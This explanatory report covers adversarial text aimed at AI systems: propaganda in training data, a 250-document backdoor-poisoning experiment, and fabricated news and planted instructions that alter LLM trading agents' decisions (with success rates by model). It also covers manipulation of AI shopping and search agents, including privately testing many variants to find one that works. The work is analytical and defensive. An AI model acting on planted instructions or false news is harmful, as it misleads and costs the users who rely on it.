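Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answer through live retrieval or through the model's training data. Retrieval is easier to detect because the answer often links to the page, which may be newer than the training data. The claim should also disappear if a researcher turns off search or blocks the site.

To show that Pravda influenced a chatbot through training, a researcher would at least need to find a claim it published in answers given without search. Even that wouldn't prove Pravda was responsible, because it copies everything from other sources, which the model may also have learned from. The best test would be to train two models on text that is identical except that only one set includes the network's pages, and compare their answers. Audits of public chatbots can't do this, and most of their evidence about Pravda consists of links in the answers,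 which suggest retrieval rather than training.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examines training data directly. Common Crawl, which many developers use for training, held only 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 but about 40,000 a year later. Those pages are still a tiny share of the archive, which developers filter before training.

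DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned these pages, because the open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. Instead, it gave the model the openings of older propaganda articles to see whether the model would continue with the original text. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

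So propaganda can enter training data, but a model won't necessarily memorise a page because it is in Common Crawl. A model that has memorised an RT story well enough to continue it may still call the story false when asked about it. DFRLab's prediction that Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models goes further than its evidence.

### What 250 documents can do

DFRLab also cites an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models on ordinary text plus documents in which gibberish followed a rare trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. Roughly the same number was enough for larger models, up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable values that store what a model has learned), even though those models trained on much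 more ordinary text.

This result may not apply to the Pravda network's false claims, even though the network publishes more than 250 articles an hour. The trigger phrase was so rare that nothing else in the training text paired it with a different response. A vast amount of text contradicts a false claim about the war in Ukraine, and the claim would have to affect answers to questions that people phrase in their own words, not just responses to one particular phrase. A few hundred pages might have more influence on a subject that almost nobody else has written about, but the experiment didn't test whether a model would come to present a false claim as true.

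## How do AI trading agents respond to fabricated news?

In simulations, AI trading agents often change their orders after reading fabricated news. When Wang and Saxena added false information to an agent's news feed, the false information changed 62% of the agent's decisions, while planted instructions changed 14%. Some misled agents earned more than they would have without the fabricated news. None of the studies described here documents a real case in which a false headline made LLM agents trade shares.

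### From market data to an order

Wang and Saxena tested a very simple agent, with 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each stock, the code gives the model the latest prices, the trading volume, recent news, the agent's available cash, any shares it already owns, and technical indicators (figures calculated from past prices, such as moving averages). The model's instructions are to follow trends by leaning towards buying when the price is above its recent averages and towards selling when it is below them. The model replies with an order and a short explanation.

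The agent receives news as ordinary text alongside the prices and doesn't check whether it is true. This seems to be normal. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), an earlier review by the same researchers, covered 15 academic trading systems and found none that both verified a news item's source and compared the item with other outlets' coverage.

Individual investors can now use agents like this. In May 2026, the US brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect other companies' AI agents to their accounts to trade shares. Interactive Brokers and Public.com also introduced AI agent features that year. In June, US lawmakers pressed the SEC on how it would supervise AI-driven trading.

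For *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026), Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov surveyed 27 people who work in financial technology. About 70% said it was at least somewhat common in their industry to use AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading decisions. The respondents may not be typical, because the researchers recruited them through private messages and social networks.

### False news against planted instructions

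Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who can only post text in public. They count any change to the agent's action or number of shares as a success, even if the agent doesn't make the trade the attacker wanted.

The study covers about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. In the main comparison, the researchers tested each of 25 passages of false information and 20 passages of instructions ten times on every stock.

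| Planted text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One concrete false claim | 79% |
| An invented panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A vague claim about the market's mood | 51% |
| **All false information** | **62%** |
| **Planted instructions** | **14%** |

Wang and Saxena's explanation is that an instruction to abandon the trading strategy conflicts with the agent's goal, while false news is the kind of input the strategy requires it to use.

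The gap between false information and instructions remains large even without the tests that fit their category poorly. A quarter of the instruction tests tried to make the agent misuse tools it didn't have. Without them, the rate for instructions rises to 16%. The false-information tests that used one-sided evidence also told the agent to consider nothing else, which is an instruction. Without them, the rate for false information rises to 64%.

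The agent repeated its original decision in all 150 runs without planted text, so random variation doesn't explain the result. However, the researchers didn't test a harmless extra passage, and some of the changes may have come from adding any text at all.

The success rate could be higher when a false item looks like ordinary news, because the main tests labelled the planted text as adversarial. But the researchers put the text straight into the agent's feed, so the tests don't show how often a post from an unknown account would reach it.

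Another experiment did not find the same advantage for false news. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of GPT-4.1 agents trading Bitcoin and four US stocks over 61 trading days. False articles, which made up a tenth of the news, switched 19% to 22% of decisions to the trade the attacker wanted. Instructions added to a tenth of social media posts switched 24% to 30%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

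Na and colleagues used a stricter definition of success, which partly explains why their rate for false news is so much lower than 62%, but not why instructions did at least as well as false news. Which attack works better probably depends on the system and on the instructions researchers try, so the 14% doesn't establish a general limit on what planted instructions can do.

### The same claim without its credibility cues

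Two false reports changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks every time. One was about a chief executive being arrested, and the other was about a finance chief resigning after admitting to inflated revenue.

Wang and Saxena then edited the arrest report without changing the claim. Removing either the source or the urgent wording cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. In a wider set of reports, marking the news as unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%.

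The agent seems to have judged the report reliable because of its style. Real breaking news also names sources and sounds urgent, so filtering out those features would make the agent miss real events.

The drop to 0% comes from one report about one stock, with five runs of each version. Wang and Saxena also cite a study of LLM forecasters in which the claimed publisher of a false article made no difference. The drop shows that credibility cues can have a large effect, but it doesn't establish how large the effect usually is.

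The attack still worked every time when the researchers added up to 240 general market headlines to the feed. None of those headlines contradicted the false report, and a denial from the company might have had more effect. But the agent changed only 7% of its decisions when a report named a different company from the one it was trading.

### What the agent was already planning

The invented indicator panels changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been planning to do nothing, but only 12% when it had been planning to buy. Wang and Saxena say this is because a fake panel can give the agent a reason to trade but can't easily prevent a purchase that the real indicators support.

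The definition of success may also explain some of the gap. The one panel printed in the paper favours buying, so it can't change the decision of an agent that was already going to buy. Concrete false claims changed 69% of decisions when the agent was going to do nothing and 100% when it was going to buy.

The same problem affects the results for agents that already owned the stock. None of the attacks changed their decisions, but these agents were planning to sell anyway, so the results don't show that owning shares protects an agent from false news.

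In a test on five stocks, false reports changed 70% of the agent's decisions when the user had set it to trade aggressively and 28% when the user had set it to trade conservatively. Under the conservative setting, false reports changed no decisions on the three stocks the agent had planned to leave alone, but the setting gave no protection on the two it had planned to buy.

### Do larger models resist?

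Wang and Saxena chose a small model because they think an agent that trades on news has to be fast and cheap. But their agent made one decision per stock per day, which would have left plenty of time for a slower model. They also tested five of the planted passages on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs of each combination.

| Planted text | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
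| Concrete false claim (two passages) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Vague claim about the market's mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Invented indicator panel | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Invented sources that agree | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| All five passages | 65% | 44% | 45% |

GPT-4o could check an invented indicator panel against the real indicators in its input, but it had nothing to check a report of an arrest against. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at resisting the concrete claims, but much worse at resisting the invented panel. Most of these percentages come from only 15 runs, so the differences between the two larger models may not be meaningful.

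The researchers also tested models from other companies, using 12 false reports that had worked well on GPT-4o-mini. When the reports appeared as ordinary headlines, they changed 46% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions, 60% of GPT-4o-mini's, 70% of GPT-4.1-mini's and 72% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's. When the same reports appeared at the end of the feed, labeled as adversarial, Claude's rate fell to 0%. A test that labels its attacks can therefore make a cautious model look much safer than it is.

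Much stronger models are now available, and GPT-5's mixed results make it hard to guess how they would do.

### Teams of agents

Some trading systems divide the work among several LLM agents. Wang and Saxena compared three such designs with a single agent on eight stocks, using one passage of each type of false information.

| Design | How it reaches a decision | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
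| Single agent | One model reads everything and decides | 75% |
| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to a trader | 28% |
| Hierarchy | Three analysts report separately to an aggregator, which advises a trader | 9% |
| Debate | Three analysts exchange views for two rounds, and a trader reads the whole debate | 74% |

The false story appeared in the analysts' output in every run of all three designs, so the designs differed in whether the trader acted on it. In the hierarchy, the aggregator compared the story with the other analysts' reports and passed on a cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts' discussion made the story look like a consensus.

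The hierarchy doesn't seem to have scored low just because it rarely trades. It made the same eight decisions as the single agent when both received ordinary news. But the researchers didn't test the hierarchy on true reports of dramatic events, so it might ignore a real arrest as readily as an invented one.

A hierarchy is also vulnerable through the agent that makes the final decision. In the system Na and colleagues tested, this agent was a risk manager, and tampering with its input changed 96% to 99% of decisions. An attacker would need internal access to the system to do this. Na and colleagues conclude that no design is inherently robust, and that majority voting helps only while most of the voting agents are unaffected.

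### How much money do misled agents lose?

Early attacks on trading programs targeted prices rather than text. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) showed that tiny changes to a stream of price data could control a trading bot's actions, and *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) found that misleading orders could hurt some traders in a simulated market. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes a similar attack on text, in which changing a word or two of an influential person's tweet and reposting it fooled programs that predict share prices.

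Three recent studies measured how false or altered news affects an LLM-based system's returns: the study by Rizvani and colleagues, *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), and *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | What the system traded | Return with real news | Return with false or altered news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizvani and colleagues | Ten large US stocks for 14 months | 19.2% | About 16% on average, 1.5% at worst |
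| Liu and colleagues | Bitcoin for 60 days | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| Yan and colleagues | About 100 US stocks for one month | 11.6% | 5.3% |

Rizvani and colleagues built a system that combined price forecasts with an LLM's rating of each headline's tone. They then altered the headlines about one stock on one day, in ways a person wouldn't notice. One method used look-alike letters to stop the program from recognising the company's name, and the other added hidden words that changed the headline's tone.

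The paper's best-known figure is a drop in annual returns of up to 17.7 percentage points, but it refers to the total return over 14 months. This was the worst result from about 8,000 simulated attacks, and it came from altering headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024. Altering headlines about Nvidia the next day raised the return by 4.6 points. The average loss was 3.7 points with look-alike letters and 3.2 points with hidden words.

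A single day can matter this much because one changed trade affects how much money is available for later ones. Luck therefore strongly influences the final return. If the run with unaltered headlines was lucky, almost any change would have looked harmful.

Look-alike letters changed returns by an average of 0.5 points for OpenAI's o3, 2.0 for GPT-5 and about 4 for the three models built for finance. A filter that converted the letters back stopped the attack completely, but an attacker could switch to characters it didn't cover. This attack also requires control over a headline before it reaches the trading system, which is harder to get than a social network account.

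Liu and colleagues used an automated system that made subtle changes to real financial news and learned from an AI trading agent's reactions. The altered news changed 16 of the agent's 60 daily decisions (26.7%) but hardly affected its return. Three other methods of writing misinformation changed fewer decisions, and the agent's return rose to between 40% and 53%. Giving the agent a summary of recent price patterns cut the number of changed decisions from 16 to 11.

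The AutoRedTrader attack planted news and also altered the agent's instructions to introduce biases such as overconfidence. An outsider who only posts articles couldn't alter those instructions. Without the altered instructions, the attack changed 14 decisions.

In the test by Yan and colleagues, an agent that chose its own tools and sources earned 7.8% without news, which was less than it earned with real news but more than it earned with fake news. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.8% with fake news. It never put more than 19% of its money into one stock, while the first agent put in up to 77%. The second agent may be more robust, but the paper gives no comparable result for it with real news. The experiment covered only a month and left out trading costs.

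TradeTrap's most damaging attack falsified the second agent's record of its own holdings and involved no news. The agent lost 61% of its money. The attack also requires access to the inside of the system.

Wang and Saxena found that an attacker could control whether a trading agent bought or sold, but not whether the trade made money. They gave the agent $10,000 and let it borrow another $10,000. Each piece of false good news led it to buy about $16,000 of shares. Over two months, repeated false good news left the account $1,309 better off on average, mainly because one of the six stocks rose sharply, while repeated false bad news left it $309 worse off.

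All these simulations replayed past prices, so the agents' orders couldn't move the market, and other traders couldn't react to the false news or correct it. The results are some evidence of the risk to one user, but very little evidence of the risk to the market.

### Could one headline move many agents at once?

A market works partly because people disagree. When one person reads a headline and sells, somebody else usually thinks the price is low enough to buy. Wang and Saxena worry that AI agents will disagree less, because many of them read the same public feeds and run on a few models. The 2013 crash started with a single tweet, and a similar post could now prompt many agents to sell within seconds, when few would buy.

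Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, describe the problem mathematically. They separate each agent's trade into a part that pushes the price towards the share's true value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N agents is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As more agents join the market, the first term shrinks because their differences cancel out, while the second term stays the same.

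The researchers estimated these values by giving seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios. The variance for a single model was 0.021, and the second term was 0.010. With 100 agents, the total variance would be about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if the agents were independent. More capable models behaved more alike, but seven models are too few to be confident about the trend.

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which the agents' orders did move the price. When the agents had accurate information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the share's true value. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high. When only LLM agents traded, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline.

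This is a much harsher test than one false headline. The comments all agreed, appeared in every round and included instructions to trade on the lower value, and every agent in a given simulation ran on the same model. The experiment shows that shared misinformation can turn helpful agents into harmful ones, but a false report denied within minutes would probably do much less damage.

Real agents may also react less uniformly. *TrustTrade* (2026) found that different LLM agents often made different decisions under identical market conditions. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, note that an LLM agent may not make the same decision when given the same input twice. Wang and Saxena also found that an agent's response depended heavily on its settings and existing plans.

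Even if AI trading agents differ, the price of a rarely traded stock could fall a long way if just a third of them sold it at the same moment. Nobody knows how many agents it would take to cause such a fall, or how many are trading now.

So far, the evidence for this danger comes from theory and simulations. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes correlated trading by LLM agents as plausible rather than observed. In their November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues list as an open question how a supervisor could examine many agents at once.

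Na and colleagues cite six-figure losses by AI agents that controlled real money, including cases in which an attacker's input got an agent to send funds to the attacker. Those thefts didn't depend on the agent believing false news about a company. A real case of agents trading on a false headline could also be hard to spot, because owners have good reason to keep a profitable agent private and, as in 2013, public market data wouldn't show why it traded.

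## How do incentives change when AI agents become major readers?

AI agents probably make it more profitable to manipulate what machines read, because agents can spend money and many people rely on the same few models, which anyone can test in private. But models are getting harder to fool, and an AI company can close a loophole for all its users at once. None of the studies described here includes a manipulator's financial records, so any estimate of the overall effect on profits relies on experiments, simulations and some old data on email spam.

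### The economics of spam

A manipulator's expected gain can be written as:

G = N × p × V − C − F

N is the number of readers the text reaches, p is the chance that it works on one of them, and V is the value of each success. C is the cost of producing and distributing the text. F is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss.

In spring 2008, computer scientists measured several of these terms for email spam. A network of hijacked computers called Storm was advertising an online pharmacy. The researchers ran some of the machines that relayed Storm's instructions and changed the links in the emails to point to a harmless copy of the pharmacy's website. The copy showed an error message at checkout, so nobody paid, but the researchers could count the people who tried.

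| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server | About 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 orders would have brought in $2,732, so V was about $98 per order and p was about one order per 12 million emails. Revenue would have been less than $8 per million emails. Spammers for hire reportedly charged a little under $80 per million, so a pharmacy that hired one would have spent over $25,000 to earn $2,732.

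Storm kept sending the emails anyway, probably because its operators were advertising their own pharmacy and paid very little to send each message. The researchers estimated that the whole network could have taken in about $3.5 million a year, though 28 orders are a shaky basis for that figure. Direct mail cost advertisers at least $250 per thousand letters and had an average response rate of around 2%. Spam could survive on a far lower rate because it cost so little to send.

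The same calculation applies to a web page aimed at AI assistants. Suppose a page costs $1, each extra sale earns the seller $5, and 1% of the answers that use the page lead to a sale. If we ignore penalties, the page pays for itself after 1/(0.01 × 5) = 20 answers.

### What is a successful manipulation worth?

A misleading answer is worth more when an agent can act on it by buying the product. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. Many of those buyers presumably paid for the product themselves, so the figures don't show how many people let an agent spend their money.

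Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much one sentence of sales talk is worth. They showed a model two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added the sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. They listed each product first equally often because models tend to favour the first option.

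At equal prices, six of the tested conditions won at least 95% of the time, so they looked equally strong. But in the price test, they were worth between 1.6% and 21.4% of the product's price. On $100 headphones, a seller could charge $1.60 to $21.40 extra, depending on the condition, and still get half the recommendations.

Some of these sentences would be useful if they were true. A model that prefers a popular product isn't necessarily making a mistake, but in this test it couldn't check whether the product was popular. The two products were also nearly identical, which makes it easier for one sentence to change the choice. The study covered 113,472 trials and seven models, but it tested the full set of sentences only on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

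Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested agents in a mock online shop with eight different products on a page. They randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, then fitted a standard model of choice:

P(j) = exp(U(j)) / Σ exp(U(k))

Each product has a score that adds up the effects of its features, and the agent's chance of picking it depends on how that score compares with the scores of all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, a label marking a product as the shop's overall pick added 1.06 to the score, which multiplied the odds of a purchase by about 2.9. This would raise a product's chance of being picked from 10% to 24.3%.

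| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label it as sponsored | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise its rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Label it as the overall pick | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

These results give sellers some bad incentives. An honest advertising label reduces their sales, although a paid placement may still be worthwhile if it gets the product a better position. Sellers also have a strong reason to buy fake reviews, because a seller whose rating rose by just 0.1 stars could charge 25% to 67% more without losing sales.

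### Cheaper bait

AI makes it cheaper to find text that sways automated readers. Allouah and colleagues had one model rewrite a product's description to appeal to another, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. Because each rewrite costs almost nothing, a seller can try many even if most fail.

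Simple text can also influence a model's ranking. In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected product information and reviews from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. They took the product that a model ranked last and added a sentence of generic praise to some of its reviews. The more reviews they changed, the higher both tested models ranked the product. The praise made no factual claims about the product, so fact-checking it would have found nothing wrong.

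### Testing on a shared model

Suppose a misleading advertisement fools 2% of people. If a million people see it, it fools about 20,000. Now suppose those people all use the same AI model, and a text has a 2% chance of working on that model. In the simplest case, the text works on everyone's model or on no one's. The expected number of people affected is still 20,000, so sharing a model doesn't by itself raise the manipulator's expected gain.

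Private testing changes that, because the manipulator can publish only a text that works. If each of n independent variants has a chance q of working, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each variant has a 2% chance of working (q = 2%) and the manipulator tests 100 of them (n = 100), the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the AI company halves q to 1%, that chance falls to 63%, but testing another 100 variants brings it back to 87%. A modest improvement in the model may therefore just double the amount of testing the manipulator has to do.

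Real tests are less reliable than this. Variants of the same text often fail for the same reason, so testing 100 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent attempts. An assistant's answers also vary between runs, and its live search may never find the page. A text that works on one model can fail on another. Kong and colleagues found that Claude ranked the most successful optimized descriptions last. But a manipulator who succeeds only on the most popular assistant may still reach enough customers.

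Each text can also affect the answers to many questions, because deep-research agents keep returning to the same user-written pages. Zhang and colleagues refer to an industry analysis of more than 4 billion citations, in which Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity.

### Fewer complaints

Email spam is hard to hide because the sender has to deliver it. Of the computers in the Storm botnet that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a single blacklist, which used decoy mailboxes to catch spammers. Some were added to the blacklist only after researchers had seen them receive instructions, typically an hour and a half later.

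Someone who plants an adversarial web page only has to wait for an agent to fetch it. The user may never open the page, and a buyer disappointed by a product may blame the assistant or bad luck. Fewer complaints lower the chance of getting caught, and therefore the expected penalty, whatever the official punishment is.

It can also be hard to prove who is responsible. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) reports tests on Bing's AI search in which one page contained instructions to promote a different page. This worked at most 25% of the time, but in 80% of the successful cases the answer didn't mention the page with the instructions, so a user would have no reason to look at it. A company that benefited could deny any connection to that page.

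Competitors have a reason to look for manipulation even if customers don't complain. A competitor can ask an assistant the questions a customer would ask and investigate suspicious recommendations, but may not find the text that caused them.

### Do agents shop around?

Agents can read many offers quickly, which ought to help honest sellers. An agent could check a false claim against dozens of other pages, and it would be more likely to notice a good product from an unknown company. In practice, the agents tested so far haven't been very good at this.

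*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which some AI agents bought for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, most buying agents still contacted only a few. Customer welfare, measured as the value of what customers wanted minus what they paid, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

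The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. First offers won 60% to 100% of the time, while third offers hardly ever won. Bansal and colleagues put the gap at 10 to 30 times. In such a market, a seller gains more from replying quickly than from improving the product. A manipulator might not need to be more persuasive than honest sellers if its offer arrives first.

This may be partly a weakness of the simulation. Its agents were simple, the businesses were invented, and nobody learned from earlier purchases. A developer could also make an agent wait for several offers before choosing one.

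An AI agent can compare only the products that a search returns, so reading the results more carefully won't help it find the ones that are missing. On one of the two shopping sites that Hou and colleagues studied, a single brand filled nearly half of the top ten results on average.

There is better evidence that models are becoming harder to fool. Bansal and colleagues added false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and planted instructions to business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while planted instructions often redirected all payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics but was vulnerable to the more aggressive instructions. Those models are more than a year old, so today's best agents may do better, but manipulators can still target people who use older or cheaper ones.

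AI companies can also suddenly make a successful text worthless. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row of the mock shop to favouring those in the top row. A seller who had paid for a place in the bottom row would have lost the benefit immediately. A text that costs $500 to develop and earns $50 a day has to keep working for more than ten days to make a profit.

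Google's scan of the web had found mostly crude attempts to plant instructions for AI agents, but in April 2026 the company predicted that such attempts would become more common and more sophisticated. It reasoned that capable agents are more valuable targets and that attackers can use agents to automate their own work.

### Gaming a known rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a general theory of how people respond when they know the rule used to judge them. In its model, one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, and the other can spend money or effort to change what the rule measures. In the paper's example, a school wants to predict which children will do well. The number of books in a child's home is a good predictor, but if the school used it for admissions, parents could buy books that nobody would read.

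An applicant in the model gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so gaming the rule is worthwhile if it costs less than 2. Suppose the school wants children whose homes have more than 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.04. No family will buy 50 or more, because 50 × 0.04 = 2. The school should therefore require 150 books. Every family that started with more than 100 will reach the new threshold, and no other family will. The school makes no mistakes, but a family with 101 books has to buy 49 that it doesn't want.

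This solution depends on how much it costs to game the threshold. If books were ten times cheaper, the school would have to require 600, and if they were free, no threshold would work. LLMs have similarly made fluent, relevant text easier to produce. A ranking system can respond by relying more on signals that are still hard to fake, such as a long record of real sales, but this puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

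Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Some features of spam are hard to change; a message meant to spread malware, for example, has to keep its link to the malware. The method classified reviews more accurately than a standard program, even when there was only a little gaming and the researchers had misjudged how hard features were for spammers to change. However, they also proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable if nothing is assumed about how hard features are to change.

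AI companies don't publish the rules by which their models choose products, and often couldn't state them. The theory still applies because outsiders can learn a secret rule by watching the decisions it produces, as a manipulator does when testing 100 variants of a text.

### A game between two sellers

Sellers also have to consider what their competitors will do. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models two sellers of identical goods who share a market worth 1. Each can try to manipulate an AI search engine, which costs c and works with probability p. If only one attempt works, that seller takes the whole market. If both work, the sellers split a market that has shrunk to β because users trust the answers less. A seller's expected profit is:

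- 1/2 if neither manipulates
- 1/2 + p/2 − c if only this seller does
- (1 − p)/2 if only the rival does
- 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c if both do

With p = 0.5, c = 0.05 and β = 0.4, this gives:

| This seller's profit | Rival holds back | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Manipulates | 0.70 | 0.375 |

The two sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by manipulating, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither seller would change alone) is for both to manipulate. Each then earns 0.375, but each would earn 0.50 if neither manipulated.

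The sellers can escape it if they meet repeatedly and each threatens to manipulate forever once the other starts. Let δ be the value a seller places on next period's profit compared with the same profit now. Holding back is then worthwhile if:

δ ≥ (0.70 − 0.50)/(0.70 − 0.375) ≈ 0.62

Patient sellers can therefore keep each other honest, but only if they notice cheating. Hu assumes they always do, which is optimistic when sellers cheat with hidden text or plausible false reviews.

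A partial defence can make cooperation harder. If manipulation always works (p = 1), cooperation requires δ of at least 0.56. Cutting p to 0.5 raises that threshold to 0.62, because mutual manipulation does less damage and is therefore a weaker threat. Cutting p to 0.1 solves the problem, because the expected gain from manipulation no longer exceeds its cost, c. Raising c always helps, and c can include an expected penalty as well as the price of the text.

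*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* found the same pattern on Bing and Perplexity. The researchers created four competing products and varied how many of their pages tried to manipulate the answer. A page always did better by trying, but when all four tried, the products got fewer recommendations than when none did. Those tests relied heavily on planted instructions. In newer tests by Chen and colleagues, planted instructions rarely worked and false evidence worked much more often, so sellers today probably face this dilemma mainly when deciding whether to invent reviews and endorsements.

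### Publishers that keep rewriting

Honest publishers also edit their pages to rank higher. If they don't know how a search engine ranks pages, copying a page that already ranks well is a sensible strategy. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) describes this as an equilibrium when publishers want to minimize how much they could regret their choice. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical and experimental work in which publishers copied highly ranked pages, and a proof that ranking purely by relevance can reduce the variety of subjects covered.

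A search engine can reduce copying by rewarding pages that differ from others. But Reinman and colleagues show that this may leave publishers with no equilibrium, so that at least one of them always has a reason to make another change. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) reports that ranking by relevance alone often has the same problem.

Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, extend these models to AI-written answers. A publisher's payoff is:

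u = r − λd

Here r is the publisher's share of the credit from citations, d is how far its page has moved from what it originally wanted to write, and λ is how much it minds that change. The AI system blends the most relevant pages with its own knowledge to produce an answer, then credits pages that are close to that answer. Every edit a publisher makes can therefore change the answer it is trying to match, whereas in ordinary search publishers aim at a fixed query.

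If the closest page gets all the credit, some versions of the game have no equilibrium. Sharing the credit more smoothly usually led to a stable result in simulations, but Dekel and colleagues could guarantee stability only for a narrow group of rules. Stability wasn't always good for users and publishers, and some unstable rules produced better results overall. The model represents pages as points in space and leaves out whether they are true, so it can't show whether the rewriting makes them less accurate.

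### Who still pays for honest content?

An agent that reads a page doesn't look at the advertisements or subscribe. It may not send the publisher a visitor either. ChatGPT cites only a small share of the pages it consults, and a user satisfied with the answer has little reason to open even those.

Suppose an independent reviewer spends $2,000 testing camping stoves and earns $20 in advertising for every thousand visits. The reviewer needs 100,000 visits to break even. If AI answers take away half of an expected 120,000 visits, the reviewer loses $800. A stove manufacturer that spends the same $2,000 on a flattering comparison and makes $30 per stove needs only 67 extra sales to break even, whether those customers read the page themselves or an agent read it for them.

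The loss of visits therefore hurts publishers that sell their visitors' attention more than those that sell a product or promote an idea. The Pravda network, an extreme example of the second kind, kept publishing at a huge rate even though hardly anyone visited its sites.

Growing machine traffic doesn't make up for the loss, and it's a poor guide to a page's influence. On the copy of Storm's pharmacy site in 2008, crawlers were about 10% of visiting addresses but made 87% of requests, not counting images. A single request from an AI company could lead to thousands of answers or none, and the publisher can't tell which from its server logs.

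Publishers can respond by charging readers, selling licences to AI companies or blocking their crawlers. Dekel and colleagues mention another model in which creators decide whether to share their work with AI platforms. If careful publishers withhold their pages and sellers don't, agents will have fewer honest sources to check false claims against.

AI companies have a reason to pay for honest content, because bad recommendations could drive users away. But they could also make money by selling influence over the recommendations. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites a study in which an agent treated sponsored listings differently depending on whom it was told it was working for. The company that writes the agent's instructions can therefore favour its advertisers over its users, even if no outsider has planted adversarial content.

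## Which defences reduce the damage?

No defence stops all adversarial text, but several reduce the damage considerably. The best current models ignore most planted instructions, although attackers who can keep revising their text still often succeed. False reports that read like true ones are harder to stop, so it also helps to limit how much an agent can spend or trade. Most defences slow decisions, and some discard real news or shut out small publishers.

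### Content filters

A content filter checks each item before the main program reads it and flags anything that looks fake. When fakes are rare, most of the flags are false alarms. Suppose one news item in 1,000 is fake, and a filter catches 95% of fakes but also flags 1% of genuine items. Out of a million items:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

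Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged items (about 9%) are fake. Catching every fake would barely change that share, because genuine items are so much more common. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share to about 49%.

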